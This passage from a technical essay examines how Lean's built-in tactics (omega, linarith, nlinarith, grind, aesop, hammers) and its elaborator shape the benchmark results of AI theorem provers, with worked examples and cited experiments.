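The model clearly helped. Searching helped too, since `search_proof` did much better than the same model suggesting a single tactic. But the experiment doesn't fairly compare learned guidance with the best that people can do by hand, because Song and colleagues used `aesop` with its default rules, and its designers expect users to add rules for their own subject. The model could also write tactics that weren't among those rules, so some of the improvement may have come from having more tactics available rather than choosing better among them. A comparison that kept the same rules and changed only their percentages would separate these two effects.

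The learned guidance also came from people, because Song and colleagues used ReProver, a model trained on human-written mathlib proofs. ReProver's prediction of what a mathlib contributor would do replaced a programmer's guess about which rule is useful.

This was 2024 work with a small model, and provers have changed a lot since then. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) describes a wave of provers trained by reinforcement learning, some of which replaced explicit search with reasoning inside the model. More recent systems let a general-purpose model use Lean's tools without special training. In Yao's tests, GPT-5.4 solved 95 percent of 423 program verification tasks in a simple loop of up to 50 calls. Adding a tree search that branched between whole conversations with the model solved more of the moderately difficult tasks at a lower cost, but the simple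 loop did better on the hardest ones.

Strong models therefore depend less on a search tree designed by people. They still work in Lean and can call `simp` and `aesop`, so they can use the choices people built into those tactics even when they plan the rest of the proof themselves.

### Programs that imitate human strategy

Some researchers have tried much more directly to program the way people prove things. In the early 1970s, Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore began a prover for theorems about programs and developed many of its heuristics by studying how they proved such theorems by hand. Its descendant, ACL2, still uses their design, called the waterfall. A goal first goes to a simplifier. If that isn't enough, the goal moves down through other stages, which may use an equation from the hypotheses and then discard it, replace a complicated expression with a variable, or drop a hypothesis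 that seems irrelevant. The last stage is induction, where the program chooses what to do induction on based on the recursive functions in the goal. Any new goals go back to the top.

Unlike `aesop`, the waterfall tries to find the induction by itself. It may first generalize the statement, as mathematicians often do, because a more general statement can be easier to prove by induction. But the more general statement might be false. According to Limperg and From, the waterfall also has so many methods that users find it hard to predict or adjust.

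Alan Bundy's proof planning, which he developed at Edinburgh in the 1980s, starts from the observation that many proofs follow a common pattern. A proof planner describes each tactic by when it should work and what it should achieve, then puts together a plan for the whole proof before carrying it out. The best-known pattern is rippling, which is for the main step of an induction. Suppose the hypothesis is (*x* + *y*) + *z* = *x* + (*y* + *z*), and the goal is the same statement with *z* + 1 in place of *z*. Rippling moves each "+ 1" outwards:

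```
(x + y) + (z + 1)  =  x + (y + (z + 1))
((x + y) + z) + 1  =  x + ((y + z) + 1)
((x + y) + z) + 1  =  (x + (y + z)) + 1
```

The last line is the hypothesis with "+ 1" added at the end of each side. `simp` could make the same rewrites, but only because somebody had already chosen that direction for the rule. Rippling chooses rewrites that bring the goal closer to the hypothesis. It can use the same equation in different directions in different places without looping, because every step has to move the difference between the goal and the hypothesis the right way.

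In the 2010s, Mohan Ganesalingam and Timothy Gowers wrote a program that solves routine university problems and explains its solutions in ordinary mathematical English. They tried to give it only steps that a mathematician would find natural, and they avoided large searches. Gowers asked readers of his blog to compare its write-ups with those of an undergraduate and a PhD student, and many couldn't tell which were the program's.

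### Are simp and aesop models of thought?

Next to these programs, `simp` and `aesop` look more like engineering compromises. The Lean community writes that the simplifier "mindlessly rewrites until it can rewrite no more". No mathematician works through a list of ten thousand equations or keeps a queue of unfinished goals ranked by percentage. The limit of 100,000 subexpressions has to do with computers rather than how people think, and `aesop`'s tree doesn't show that people search for proofs that way.

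The tactics were designed for human understanding as well as speed. The designers of `aesop` chose a tree search partly because it resembles the way people build a proof in Lean, so users can follow it. According to *Simplification vs Rewriting* in the Lean Language Reference, `simp` puts problems into a standard form that suits both human understanding and further automation. The tactics' rules also record many judgements about which expressions are simple and which steps are worth trying first.

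These judgements reflect what people find obvious, readable and easy to maintain more than how they come up with ideas. The idea in a proof often lies in the induction that `aesop` leaves to the user, or in the objects that it can't find. The waterfall and proof planning reflect more of how people find such ideas, but calling `simp` or `aesop` alone doesn't expose a prover trained in Lean to them.

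## Arithmetic and combined solvers: omega, linarith and grind

Whether `simp` or `aesop` proves a goal depends heavily on which rules it has been given. Some arithmetic tactics depend less on such choices, because certain classes of problem have known decision procedures, which are algorithms that always stop with the right answer. Two decision procedures for the same class must therefore agree on every problem, whoever wrote them. People still choose which class to cover, how to translate goals into it, how long to search and what to try first.

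### omega and array programs

`omega` proves statements about whole numbers that involve addition, multiplication by fixed numbers, and comparisons. This is called linear integer arithmetic. The tactic implements a method that Pugh (1992) published in *The Omega Test*. Pugh designed it for compilers, which can reorder the steps of a program only if they know which steps use the same array element. One of his examples is this loop:

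```
for i = 1 to 100
  for j = i to 100
    A[i, j+1] = A[100, j]
```

Every read is in row 100, so a pass can write an element that is read only if `i` is 100. Since `j` starts at `i`, `j` must also be 100, and the pass writes to column 101. No pass reads that column, so no element is both read and written. The Omega test proves this by showing that a set of equations and inequalities has no integer solution.

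Lean's tactic assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a contradiction in the same way. A very small case is 3 ≤ 2*x* ≤ 3, which has the solution *x* = 1.5 but no integer solution. `omega` divides each inequality by the common factor of its coefficients and rounds the result:

```
3 ≤ 2x   becomes   x ≥ 1.5   and then   x ≥ 2
2x ≤ 3   becomes   x ≤ 1.5   and then   x ≤ 1
```

No number is both at least 2 and at most 1, so `omega` has its contradiction.

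In larger problems, `omega` deals with the equalities next. If a variable has a coefficient of 1 or −1, `omega` solves for it and substitutes the result everywhere else. The equation 3*x* + 5*y* = 7 has no such variable, so `omega` creates one. It takes the smallest coefficient, 3, adds 1 to get 4, and replaces each number in 3*x* + 5*y* − 7 = 0 with a small remainder after division by 4:

```
−x + y + 1 = 4k        for some integer k
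x = y + 1 − 4k
2y − 3k = 1            after substituting and dividing by 4
```

The new equation has smaller coefficients, and repeating the step eventually produces a coefficient of 1. Pugh knew of another way to remove equalities, but he preferred this one because it was simpler and suited problems where more equalities might appear later.

Once only inequalities remain, `omega` picks a variable and combines each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. For example, *y* + 1 ≤ *x* and 3*x* ≤ 12 give 3*y* + 3 ≤ 12, which simplifies to *y* ≤ 3 and no longer contains *x*. `omega` continues until it finds a contradiction or runs out of variables.

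### The steps that Lean's omega leaves out

Eliminating a variable can lose information about whole numbers. Pugh made up this problem to force his test to work hard:

```
 27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45
−10 ≤  7x −  9y ≤ 4
```

Eliminating *x* leaves 1 and 2 as the possible values of *y*. If *y* is 1, *x* must lie between about 1.27 and 1.86. If *y* is 2, *x* must lie between about 1.14 and 1.73. Neither range contains an integer, so the problem has no solution, but the inequalities for *y* alone don't show this.

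Pugh compares elimination to casting a shadow. A thin object can cast a shadow over an integer point without containing one. His full test therefore also computes a "dark shadow", which includes only places where the object is thick enough to guarantee an integer point. If the ordinary shadow contains integer points but the dark one doesn't, the test searches thin slices near the object's edges. In this example, it checks 16 slices and finds no integer points.

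According to Lean's *omega* documentation, the tactic doesn't yet use the dark shadow or search the slices (the "grey shadows"), so it must fail on Pugh's example even though the constraints do contradict each other. Eliminating a variable loses no information if all of its lower bounds, or all of its upper bounds, have a coefficient of 1, so `omega` eliminates such variables first when it can. Lean's developers report that failures from the missing steps seem relatively rare in practice.

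The documentation for mathlib3, the Lean 3 library, describes an earlier `omega` with the same omission. Rocq's *Omega* calls its version "only partial" for this reason. The omission in all three implementations suggests that people mostly try to prove arithmetic facts with small, simple coefficients, but the evidence is weak because the later developers may have followed the earlier ones.

### Translation and order of work

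`omega` first translates the goal and hypotheses into linear constraints on integers. It turns *x* > *y* into *x* ≥ *y* + 1 and treats natural numbers as integers that are at least 0. To handle division by a fixed number, it introduces a new variable for the quotient and adds inequalities that determine its value.

Subtraction of natural numbers takes more work. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so every *a* − *b* has two cases. If *b* ≤ *a*, the subtraction is ordinary, and if *a* < *b*, the answer is 0. The Lean 3 version put both cases into the problem at the start, and each different subtraction doubled its size, so five could make it 32 times as large. The current `omega` splits into cases only if it can't find a contradiction without them. It takes the splits in the order they arrived, and its developers say they haven't tried to optimise this order.

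The translation also limits which contradictions `omega` can find. `omega` treats *a* * *b* and *b* * *a* as unrelated unknowns, so it doesn't find the contradiction when one is negative and the other positive. The developers have put fixing this on their to-do list.

If a solver is complete, meaning that it can settle every problem in its class, its answers reveal nothing about its author, because any correct program would give the same ones. The choice of class, the translation and the missing steps can still reveal something about the author. The order of work affects which statements a complete solver proves only when there is a limit, because a bad order can use up the time before the solver finds a proof.

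### linarith and its certificates

`linarith` also looks for contradictions among linear inequalities, but its method suits real and rational numbers. It searches for nonnegative multipliers that make the inequalities add up to something impossible, such as 0 < 0. Suppose *x* ≤ 2*y* and *y* ≤ 3, and the goal is *x* + *y* ≤ 9. `linarith` assumes the opposite, *x* + *y* > 9, and moves everything to one side of each inequality:

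```
1 × ( x − 2y     ≤ 0 )
3 × ( y − 3      ≤ 0 )
1 × ( 9 − x − y  < 0 )
----------------------
      0          < 0
```

The multipliers 1, 3 and 1 are the certificate. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. In Mathlib, a program called an "untrusted oracle" searches for the multipliers, and Mathlib turns them into a proof term for the kernel to check. According to the mathlib3 documentation, users can replace the oracle with any function that returns suitable multipliers. Rocq's *Micromega* describes a similar design.

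A classical theorem guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no real solution. As with `omega`, mathematics determines the answer to each problem the tactic covers, but people chose which problems to cover. A hypothesis *x* ≠ 0 means that *x* is either below or above zero. Ten such hypotheses would give 1,024 combinations, so the `linarith` of Lean 3 didn't split them. It proved equalities by proving ≤ and ≥ in two separate runs. Multipliers alone can't refute 3 ≤ 2*x* ≤ 3 for an integer *x*, since the real number *x* = 1.5 satisfies both inequalities.

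### Guessing what to multiply

`nlinarith` extends `linarith` to some problems that involve products of variables. It adds new facts to the list and then runs `linarith`, which treats each product as if it were a single variable. The facts come from two rules in the source code, which Aniva (2024) quotes in a discussion among Lean users:

- If the square of a term *t* appears in the problem, add *t*² ≥ 0.
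- For every pair of comparisons with zero, add the comparison for their product.

Suppose *x* ≥ 2 and *y* ≥ 3, and the goal is *xy* + 6 ≥ 3*x* + 2*y*. The second rule multiplies *x* − 2 ≥ 0 by *y* − 3 ≥ 0 and gets *xy* − 3*x* − 2*y* + 6 ≥ 0, which is the goal rearranged.

Each new fact is true, but no theorem guarantees that these are the facts a proof needs. To prove *a*² + *b*² ≥ 2*ab*, for example, a mathematician would probably start from (*a* − *b*)² ≥ 0, since expanding it gives the result. Neither rule adds this fact, because the square of *a* − *b* doesn't appear in the problem, so the user or an AI prover has to supply it.

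The rules are therefore a human heuristic. Squares and products of two known facts often help in the inequalities that people write, and ten comparisons already give about fifty products. Adding products of three facts, or squares of every difference, would have proved more theorems but taken more computation. Complete methods exist for polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, but they are often too slow to use.

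### How grind combines several methods

`grind` is a newer tactic that borrows ideas from SMT solvers, automatic provers that engineers often use to verify programs. The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares it to several engines sharing a whiteboard. Each engine reads the facts on the board and adds whatever it can derive. `grind` always assumes the goal is false and stops once the board contains a contradiction.

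One of these engines performs congruence closure. It groups terms that are equal and uses the rule that if *a* = *b*, then *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). The Lean Language Reference's *Linear Integer Arithmetic* gives an example that needs both this engine and the arithmetic solver. Suppose *f* is a function on the integers, *f*(*x*) = 0, and *y* is an integer with 0 ≤ *y* ≤ 1 and *y* ≠ 1. The goal is to prove that *f*(*x* + *y*) = 0.

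The arithmetic solver derives that *y* is 0, so *x* + *y* equals *x*, and puts this equality on the board. Congruence closure then derives that *f*(*x* + *y*) equals *f*(*x*), which is 0. The proof fails if a user turns off the sharing of such equalities. Lean's developers left sharing on by default even though it enlarges the search.

The integer solver in `grind` is complete for linear integer arithmetic. The manual shows `grind` proving that the inequalities in Pugh's hard example contradict each other, so a prover that calls `grind` can solve a problem that `omega` can't. Users can also let the solver accept fractions as solutions, which makes it faster but incomplete. The solver isn't complete for nonlinear arithmetic. It treats *x* * *x* as an ordinary unknown that could equal −1, so `grind` can't prove *x* * *x* ≥ 0 in the manual's example. `nlinarith` has a rule for this case.

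### Patterns, splits and limits set by hand

A library theorem usually holds for every *x*, so `grind` uses E-matching to choose which values of *x* to try. Each theorem has a pattern, and when a term `grind` has already recorded matches it, `grind` adds that instance of the theorem to its facts. The match can use known equalities, so the term doesn't have to look exactly like the pattern.

The Lean Language Reference's *E‑matching* shows that the choice of pattern can determine whether `grind` finds a proof. Let *f* add 1 to a natural number and let *g* subtract 1, so *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x*. Suppose *f*(*b*) and *f*(*c*) both equal *a*, and the goal is *b* = *c*. With the pattern *g*(*f*(*x*)), `grind` fails because *g* doesn't appear in the problem. With the pattern *f*(*x*), it adds *g*(*f*(*b*)) = *b* and *g*(*f*(*c*)) = *c*, and the proof follows. Patterns that are too general add too many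 facts. In another of the manual's examples, three theorems about lists keep triggering one another and produce longer and longer terms, and adding an exception to one of the patterns stops this.

People can choose a pattern themselves or tag a theorem and let a built-in heuristic choose one. Lean's developers have already tagged the common theorems in the standard library, which matters when researchers compare tools. In *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026), the Lean tool *QuerySMT* did better than `grind` on problems about integers and natural numbers, even though, as the paper notes, `grind` had extra hints from such tags.

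When the engines can't make further progress, `grind` splits the problem into cases. By default, it splits "if" expressions but not most implications, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Case Analysis*. Users can limit how many splits it makes along one branch and tag their own definitions as suitable for splitting. One example defines `Not30` to hold for numbers above or below 30. `grind` can't prove that such a number isn't 30 until the user tags the definition.

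Lean's developers also decided which problems `grind` isn't meant to solve. They advise against using it for large puzzles, such as a Sudoku with 200 yes-or-no variables. They recommend `bv_decide` instead, which calls an external solver and checks its certificate.

### How much the hand-set choices matter

Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) tested some of these choices in *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*. At 4,120 points where `grind` could split in more than one way, they tried each option while keeping the rest of the proof the same. Always choosing the option that led to the fewest splits would have reduced the total number of splits by only about 4 percent. But 675 of `grind`'s own choices led to a timeout, and in 97 of those cases another split would have proved the goal.

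The researchers trained four models to choose the better split using features such as the number of cases. On the 97 failures, the models succeeded 30 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a random alternative. The models seem to have made much the same mistakes as the hand-written rule. Often `grind` has to try a branch before it becomes clear whether the branch will grow out of control.

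Trying each split briefly on a copy of the goal worked much better. Wang and colleagues tested this on 44 theorems whose proof attempts had included one of these bad choices. Ordinary `grind` proved 39. With the trial method always on, it proved the other five but lost two it had proved before. Using the trial method only when ordinary `grind` failed proved all 44. They picked theorems where a better split was available, so the gain on ordinary problems would be smaller.

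They also trained a small network to discard theorem instances that looked useless. This made `grind` about 5 percent faster, but it proved only two more theorems out of 855, and the gain came from a group of nearly identical problems. Learning did little to improve on the hand-written heuristics in these tests, though the models were small.

In another experiment, they gave `grind` the library theorems that a known proof used. It proved 27 problems it had failed on before, but failed on 20 of the 76 it had solved without the theorems. The extra theorems were true and relevant, but matching them produced so many new facts that the search ran out of time. A complete solver with no limits would never fail this way. An AI prover that trains with `grind` may therefore do better if it learns to leave some true facts out of a call, a habit that would come from the tactic's heuristics and limits.

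## How much of a prover's success comes from built-in tactics

If the `grind` tactic can prove a theorem in one call, any AI prover that calls it gets credit for the proof. A benchmark score therefore combines what the model worked out with what programmers built into the tactics. Researchers have mostly tried to separate the two by testing similar models in different proof assistants, or by running the tactics without a model. They have rarely tested a model with the tactics removed.

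### The same problems in Metamath and Lean

Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, tested two versions of GPT-f, an OpenAI language model that writes proofs step by step. One worked in Lean and could use its tactics. The other worked in Metamath, where each step applies one earlier theorem. Both versions had 700 million parameters and had first trained on the same mathematical text from the web. Each search could expand 128 goals and try 16 steps on each. These are the results on the 244 test problems, along with those of a simple program that tries tactics from a fixed list:

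| System | pass@1 | pass@8 | Average steps in the proofs it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f in Metamath | 1.3% | 1.6% | 20.3 |
| GPT-f in Lean | 24.6% | 29.2% | 2.5 |
| Fixed list of tactics in Lean | 18.0% | – | 1.8 |

Zheng and colleagues suspected that Lean's powerful tactics were the main reason for the gap between the two versions of GPT-f. One of their examples is the statement that if *a*² + *b*² = 2, then *ab* ≤ 1. In Lean, GPT-f proved it in one line:

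```
nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The terms in brackets give `nlinarith` the facts that *a*², *b*² and (*a* − *b*)² are all at least 0. The last fact matters most because it gives 2*ab* ≤ *a*² + *b*² = 2, and `nlinarith` doesn't add it by itself. The model supplied that fact, and the tactic then did the algebra. The Metamath version failed on this problem, which would have taken a very large number of small steps.

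Each version also learned from its own proof assistant's library, and the Lean version trained on extra examples taken from the inner structure of Lean proofs. Both had the same search limit, but it hurt the Metamath version more. Even simple exercises can take hundreds of steps in Metamath, and if every step needs its own expansion, a search that stops after 128 expansions can't find such a proof, however good the model is. Metamath proofs are long partly because Metamath has no tactics, so their length helps explain the gap, but a larger search budget might have narrowed it. The experiment gives good reason to think that tactics helped GPT-f a great deal, but it doesn't show that they made it 19 times better.

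Lean provers have since surpassed these scores. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that Goedel-Prover-V2 has reached 88.1 percent on the same benchmark and Seed-Prover 99.6 percent. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with models this strong.

### Tactics without a model

The fixed list in the table, which Zheng and colleagues call the tidy baseline, contains 17 tactics. The program tries `nlinarith`, `linarith`, `ring_nf` and `norm_num` first, then the others, and repeats this on the goals that result. It solved 23 problems by trying each tactic once on the original goal. It solved 44 with eight rounds, and no more with up to 128. GPT-f's score on a single attempt was only 6.6 percentage points higher than the baseline's.

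The benchmark suits these tactics. It is mostly algebra, number theory and inequalities, partly because geometry and combinatorics were harder to formalize. When a competition problem asks for a number, the formal version usually includes the answer, so the prover only has to prove that answer correct. On theorems from mathlib, a similar program without the four arithmetic tactics proved 10.5 percent, while a language model had proved 48.4 percent.

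The results in Isabelle were similar. Its main automation tool, Sledgehammer, sends a goal to external automatic provers and uses what they find to build an Isabelle proof. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), Sledgehammer alone solved 10.4 percent of the miniF2F test problems. Trying 11 common tactics, such as `auto` and `arith`, for up to 10 seconds each before calling Sledgehammer raised this to 20.9 percent. At the time, the learned prover HyperTree Proof Search had reached 41.0 percent.

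### Hammers for Lean

Tools like Sledgehammer, known as hammers, first choose premises, which are definitions and theorems from the library that might help with the goal. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents LeanHammer, a hammer for Lean that combines `aesop` with an external prover and a tactic that rebuilds the external prover's proofs in Lean. Only the premise selection uses a trained model, which learned from the premises people used in their own proofs.

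They tested LeanHammer on 500 Mathlib theorems that they had kept out of the training data. Here a theorem counts as proved if any of four configurations of the hammer succeeded:

| Source of the premises | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| No premises | 16.9% |
| MePo, a selection method programmed by hand | 27.5% |
| Trained model | 33.3% |
| The human proof of the same theorem | 43.0% |

The trained model nearly doubled the score over using no premises, but it beat the hand-programmed method by only 5.8 percentage points. Combining the two methods raised the score to 37.6 percent, so they must often pick different premises. Bad choices can also lower the score. When ReProver, a model trained to help with the next tactic, chose the premises, LeanHammer's default configuration proved 12.0 percent of the theorems, fewer than with no premises.

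Zhu and colleagues also turned off parts of the automation while keeping the trained model. The default configuration proved 30.1 percent of the theorems, compared with 24.1 percent without the external prover and 21.3 percent without `aesop`. Each part can therefore partly compensate for the loss of the other.

In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) ran a much larger test in which no language model searched for proofs. They gave each tool 10 seconds on each of 196,083 Mathlib theorems. Their hammer, which uses the external prover Vampire, proved 49 percent. The hammer, `grind`, `aesop`, `simp_all` and two tools based on the prover Duper together proved 64 percent.

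However, Bodingbauer and Kovács gave the tools the theorems that appeared in each human proof, so a person had already chosen the premises. The tactics could also use any rules that Mathlib's contributors had tagged by that point, and sometimes an earlier theorem was much the same as the one being proved. The result suggests that most proofs in Mathlib are routine for automation once somebody knows which theorems to use, but finding those theorems can be the hard part.

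### How a test can flatter the tactics

Tests can easily overstate how much tactics can prove. If a researcher loads all of Mathlib and runs `simp_all` on a theorem that has a `simp` tag, the tactic can prove the theorem by using the theorem itself. *Lean-auto* (2025) warns that such tests unfairly favour `simp_all` and `aesop`.

`grind` can also benefit from library material that comes after the theorem it is trying to prove. In *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction*, it first appeared to solve 1,458 problems about lists, but it solved 439 when limited to what was available at each problem's place in the library. Bodingbauer and Kovács prevented this by recreating the library as it stood just before each theorem.

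### What a tactic-only score leaves out

A tactic may be unable to prove a theorem by itself but still prove many of the steps in a longer proof. *Thor* (2022) gives an example from Isabelle in which a person writes the intermediate claims and Sledgehammer proves each one. AI provers can divide the work in the same way.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems:

- A solver proves 20 by itself.
- A model that isn't allowed to use the solver proves 10 others.
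- In another 30, the model has to break up the problem or supply a hint, and the solver has to finish.
- Nothing works on the remaining 40.

Together, the model and the solver prove 60 problems. The solver alone proves 20, which suggests that the model contributed 40. The model alone proves 10, which suggests that the solver contributed 50. These contributions add up to 90 because the 30 problems that needed both the model and the solver are counted twice.

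The miniF2F paper reports what the tactics did without GPT-f but not what GPT-f did in Lean without the tactics, so only the first subtraction is possible. The proof that *ab* ≤ 1 may well belong with the 30. The fixed list of tactics failed on it, and GPT-f used `nlinarith` for the algebra.

### Taking tactics away and adding them

The clearest experiment would be to train the same prover with and without Lean's automation, using the same problems and amount of computation. There seems to be no such published experiment with a recent prover.

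Fan and DeDeo (2026), in *Ablation and the Meno*, describe software that could help. It can withhold chosen groups of Lean tactics from an AI agent. Fan and DeDeo sort the tactics into five levels:

| Level | What the tactics do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic steps | `apply`, `exact` |
| 1 | Organise a proof | `have`, `rw` |
| 2 | Simplify or normalise | `simp`, `ring` |
| 3 | Solve or search | `omega`, `linarith`, `grind` |
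| 4 | Handle one area of mathematics | `continuity` |

Removing levels 2 to 4 would show how an agent performs without most automation. Fan and DeDeo were studying a different question, so they removed only tactics that can introduce the axiom of choice, such as `by_contra`, which starts a proof by contradiction. Their agent, based on Claude models, repeatedly proved three textbook theorems with and without this restriction, and could always use `simp`, `ring` and `omega`. The paper reports how many proofs they analysed but no success rates, so it doesn't show how much harder the restriction made the task.

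Removing tactics only at test time would also be a narrower test than retraining the prover without them. A prover that has always used `linarith` may never have learned to do the algebra in small steps. It could fail badly without the tactic, even if a copy trained without `linarith` would have learned to manage.

Researchers have also tried giving a model more tactics. *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (2025) reports a test of Copra, a language-model prover, on 50 theorems. Copra proved 11 with the ordinary tactics. It proved 30, without further training, after the researchers added tactics their program had discovered. But the researchers had chosen theorems whose proofs could use at least one of the new tactics, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary theorems.

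### Do stronger models need tactics less?

Today's best provers solve far more than the old tactic lists could. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult university competition, and that two other systems solved all 12. The tidy baseline solved only 18 percent of miniF2F, so solving most of that benchmark takes more than trying a few tactics. But a prover could score 99.6 percent on it and still finish nearly every proof with `linarith` or `norm_num`.

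miniF2F isn't a perfect measure of mathematical ability either. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found differences between the formal and informal versions of more than half of its problems. Some of these were simplifications, which could make a problem easier for a model or a tactic.

Counting the tactics that provers use might help. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) counts tactics in 79,910 proofs from the library, but nobody seems to have published a similar count for the strongest recent provers. Such a count could also mislead. In one example from Kripner and Straka, their prover found a 30-step proof that *x*² + 49 = (*x* + 7*i*)(*x* − 7*i*), where 22 of the steps used the rewriting tactic `rw`. A program that removes unnecessary steps cut the proof to three:

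```
rw [← sub_eq_zero]
ring_nf
norm_num
```

`ring_nf` and `norm_num` made nearly all the useful progress in the proof, though counting the original steps would suggest that it relied mainly on small rewrites. In one training run, the program shortened 59 percent of the proofs that had more than one step.

Models can rely on automation too much. In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested several provers on 5,560 problems and found that they often replaced a multi-step argument with a single call to `aesop` or `linarith`. The best prover solved only 16.46 percent with 32 attempts per problem. Another, Goedel-Prover, solved 17.47 percent of the high school algebra problems but none in discrete mathematics. Yu and colleagues blame the training data, which contained much more algebra. Lean's tactics may have contributed too, since they can do a lot of routine algebra but are less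 useful in combinatorics.

Models can also use automation too little. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini avoided Sledgehammer unless told to use it. The study's prompt instructed the model, partly in capital letters, to use the tool for every intermediate result. How much a model uses tactics therefore depends on its instructions as well as its ability.

Stronger models probably keep using tactics and use them better. A stronger model should more often find a hint like (*a* − *b*)² ≥ 0, which lets `nlinarith` solve more problems. It may also be able to write out the algebra without the tactic, but this is unnecessary when one call is enough.

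## From typed text to formal term and back: the elaborator and the goal printer

When GPT-f gave `nlinarith` the hint `sq_nonneg (a - b)`, the elaborator filled in the type of *a* and *b* (the real numbers), which subtraction to use, and where Lean could find the ordering of the real numbers. The pretty printer removes most of these details before the prover receives its next goal. People decided what each program adds or removes, and the kernel would accept the same finished terms if they had decided differently.

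An elaborator has to infer what an ordinary mathematical text leaves implicit and settle what it leaves ambiguous, as de Moura, Avigad and colleagues explain in *Elaboration in Dependent Type Theory* (2015). The paper describes the elaborator in an early version of Lean. Lean 4 has a new one, but it does the same main jobs.

### Filling in what the user leaves out

The process starts with notation, which Lean's users can extend with their own symbols. One line is enough to make a symbol stand for a function. In *The Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language*, de Moura and Ullrich (2021) show how macros expand such a line, in several steps, into a rule for reading the symbol and a rule for replacing it. This flexibility is meant to help human users. In *Beyond Notations*, Ullrich and de Moura (2022) write that it lowers the "cognitive burden" of handling complex mathematical objects.

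Some symbols have several meanings. In the Lean library of 2015, ⁻¹ could turn a number into its inverse, or a proof of *a* = *b* into a proof of *b* = *a*. The elaborator chose the meaning that fitted the types.

Next come the arguments that users don't type. The function `append`, which joins two lists, needs to know what type of item the lists contain, but its author can mark this argument as implicit. The elaborator then puts a hole in its place:

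```
typed:         append l₁ l₂
with a hole:   append ?M l₁ l₂
completed:     append Nat l₁ l₂
```

If `l₁` is a list of natural numbers and `append` takes a list of `?M`, then `?M` must be `Nat`. Unification means finding values for holes such as `?M` that make two expressions match.

Unification can have several answers. Suppose *a* = *b*, and a known fact mentions *a* three times. Replacing some or all of these with *b* gives seven different facts, and the elaborator must infer from context which one the user wants. No algorithm can solve every such problem, so de Moura and colleagues aimed for one that handles what people write in practice. It solves easy constraints first, goes back when a guess fails, and gives up after a set number of steps. An earlier version also considered more possible values for certain holes. Removing this feature broke only three theorems in the developers'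 library, and typing the missing arguments fixed them all. The elaborator's abilities therefore depend partly on which proofs its developers had.

The elaborator must also decide when to unfold a name, which means replacing it with its definition. Doing so every time would be too slow, so users can mark definitions as easier or harder to unfold. The kernel ignores these marks. Suppose a user defines `x` as 5. According to the Lean Language Reference, `rfl`, which proves equations by computation, can unfold `x` to prove that it equals 5, but `simp` doesn't unfold it by default.

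Lean's developers still adjust these limits. Version 4.33.0, from August 2026, enforces them in more places by default. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), this is the change most likely to need attention when people update their projects. A prover trained on older proofs may write steps that no longer work, even though the theorems are still true.

### Finding the right operation and converting types

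The `*` in `s * t` could mean multiplication of numbers, matrices or many other things. Lean finds the right operation with type classes. Library authors declare instances, such as "the natural numbers have this multiplication", and the elaborator searches them once it has determined the type of `s`. One instance can depend on another. If somebody had declared only that the natural numbers form a semigroup (a set with an associative multiplication), the elaborator could still find the multiplication in two steps.

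Mathlib's contributors built such complex networks of instances that Lean 3's search could take exponential time when several routes led to the same structure. De Moura and Ullrich describe a new search for Lean 4 that stores and reuses earlier results.

Some instances record an arbitrary choice. The class `Inhabited` supplies a default element for a type, and de Moura and Ullrich choose `false` for their example type of Boolean expressions, though any other expression would have been just as valid.

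If the types still don't match, the elaborator looks for a coercion, a function that converts one type to another. In a list that mixes natural numbers and integers, it converts the natural numbers to integers. The place where it inserts a coercion can affect the result. Suppose *x* is a rational number and *n* is a natural number:

```
typed:             x + n / 2
what Lean 4 uses:  x + (↑n) / 2
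another option:    x + ↑(n / 2)
```

The arrow marks the coercion. If *n* is 1, Lean's version adds one half to *x*. The other option divides first, while *n* is still a natural number, so it adds 0.

### Why 1/2 = 0 has a proof

Lean accepts this:

```
example : 1 / 2 = 0 := rfl
```

Neither the kernel nor the elaborator has made a mistake. The elaborator goes through roughly these steps:

1. The parser groups the text as (1 / 2) = 0.
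2. The elaborator replaces `/` with a general division function and leaves the type of the numbers as a hole.
3. Unification requires both sides of the equation to have the same type, but nothing in the text determines which type that is.
4. The search for a division operation has to wait until the type is known.
5. A default rule makes the numerals natural numbers.
6. The search finds division of natural numbers, which rounds down, so 1 / 2 is 0 and `rfl` proves the equation by computation.

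Adding the type annotation in `(1 : Rat) / 2 = 0` makes the first numeral a rational number. Unification then gives the other numerals the same type, and the statement becomes false.

The default makes sense for a system that is also a programming language, since programmers mostly use whole numbers for counting and for positions in a list. But a mathematician reads 1/2 as one half. If *x* is a real number, Lean with Mathlib reads `x ^ (1/2)` as *x* to the power 0, which is 1. Someone who means the square root has to write `x ^ (1/2 : ℝ)`. If a training problem contains the shorter version, a prover is rewarded for proving a statement that nobody intended.

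### How a typing mistake can become a variable

Informal mathematics often uses letters without introducing them. Lean allows this too, through a feature called automatic implicit parameters. For example, a function that takes a list of items of type `α` can mention `α` without declaring it first. Lean's *Additional Conveniences* explains that this can greatly simplify definitions with many implicit parameters.

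The feature can also hide mistakes. Suppose somebody wants to state that if *n* < *m*, then *n* ≤ *m*, but types `k` instead of the last `m`:

```
theorem le_of_less (n m : Nat) (h : n < m) : n ≤ k
```

Lean treats this as if the user had written:

```
theorem le_of_less {k : Nat} (n m : Nat) (h : n < m) : n ≤ k
```

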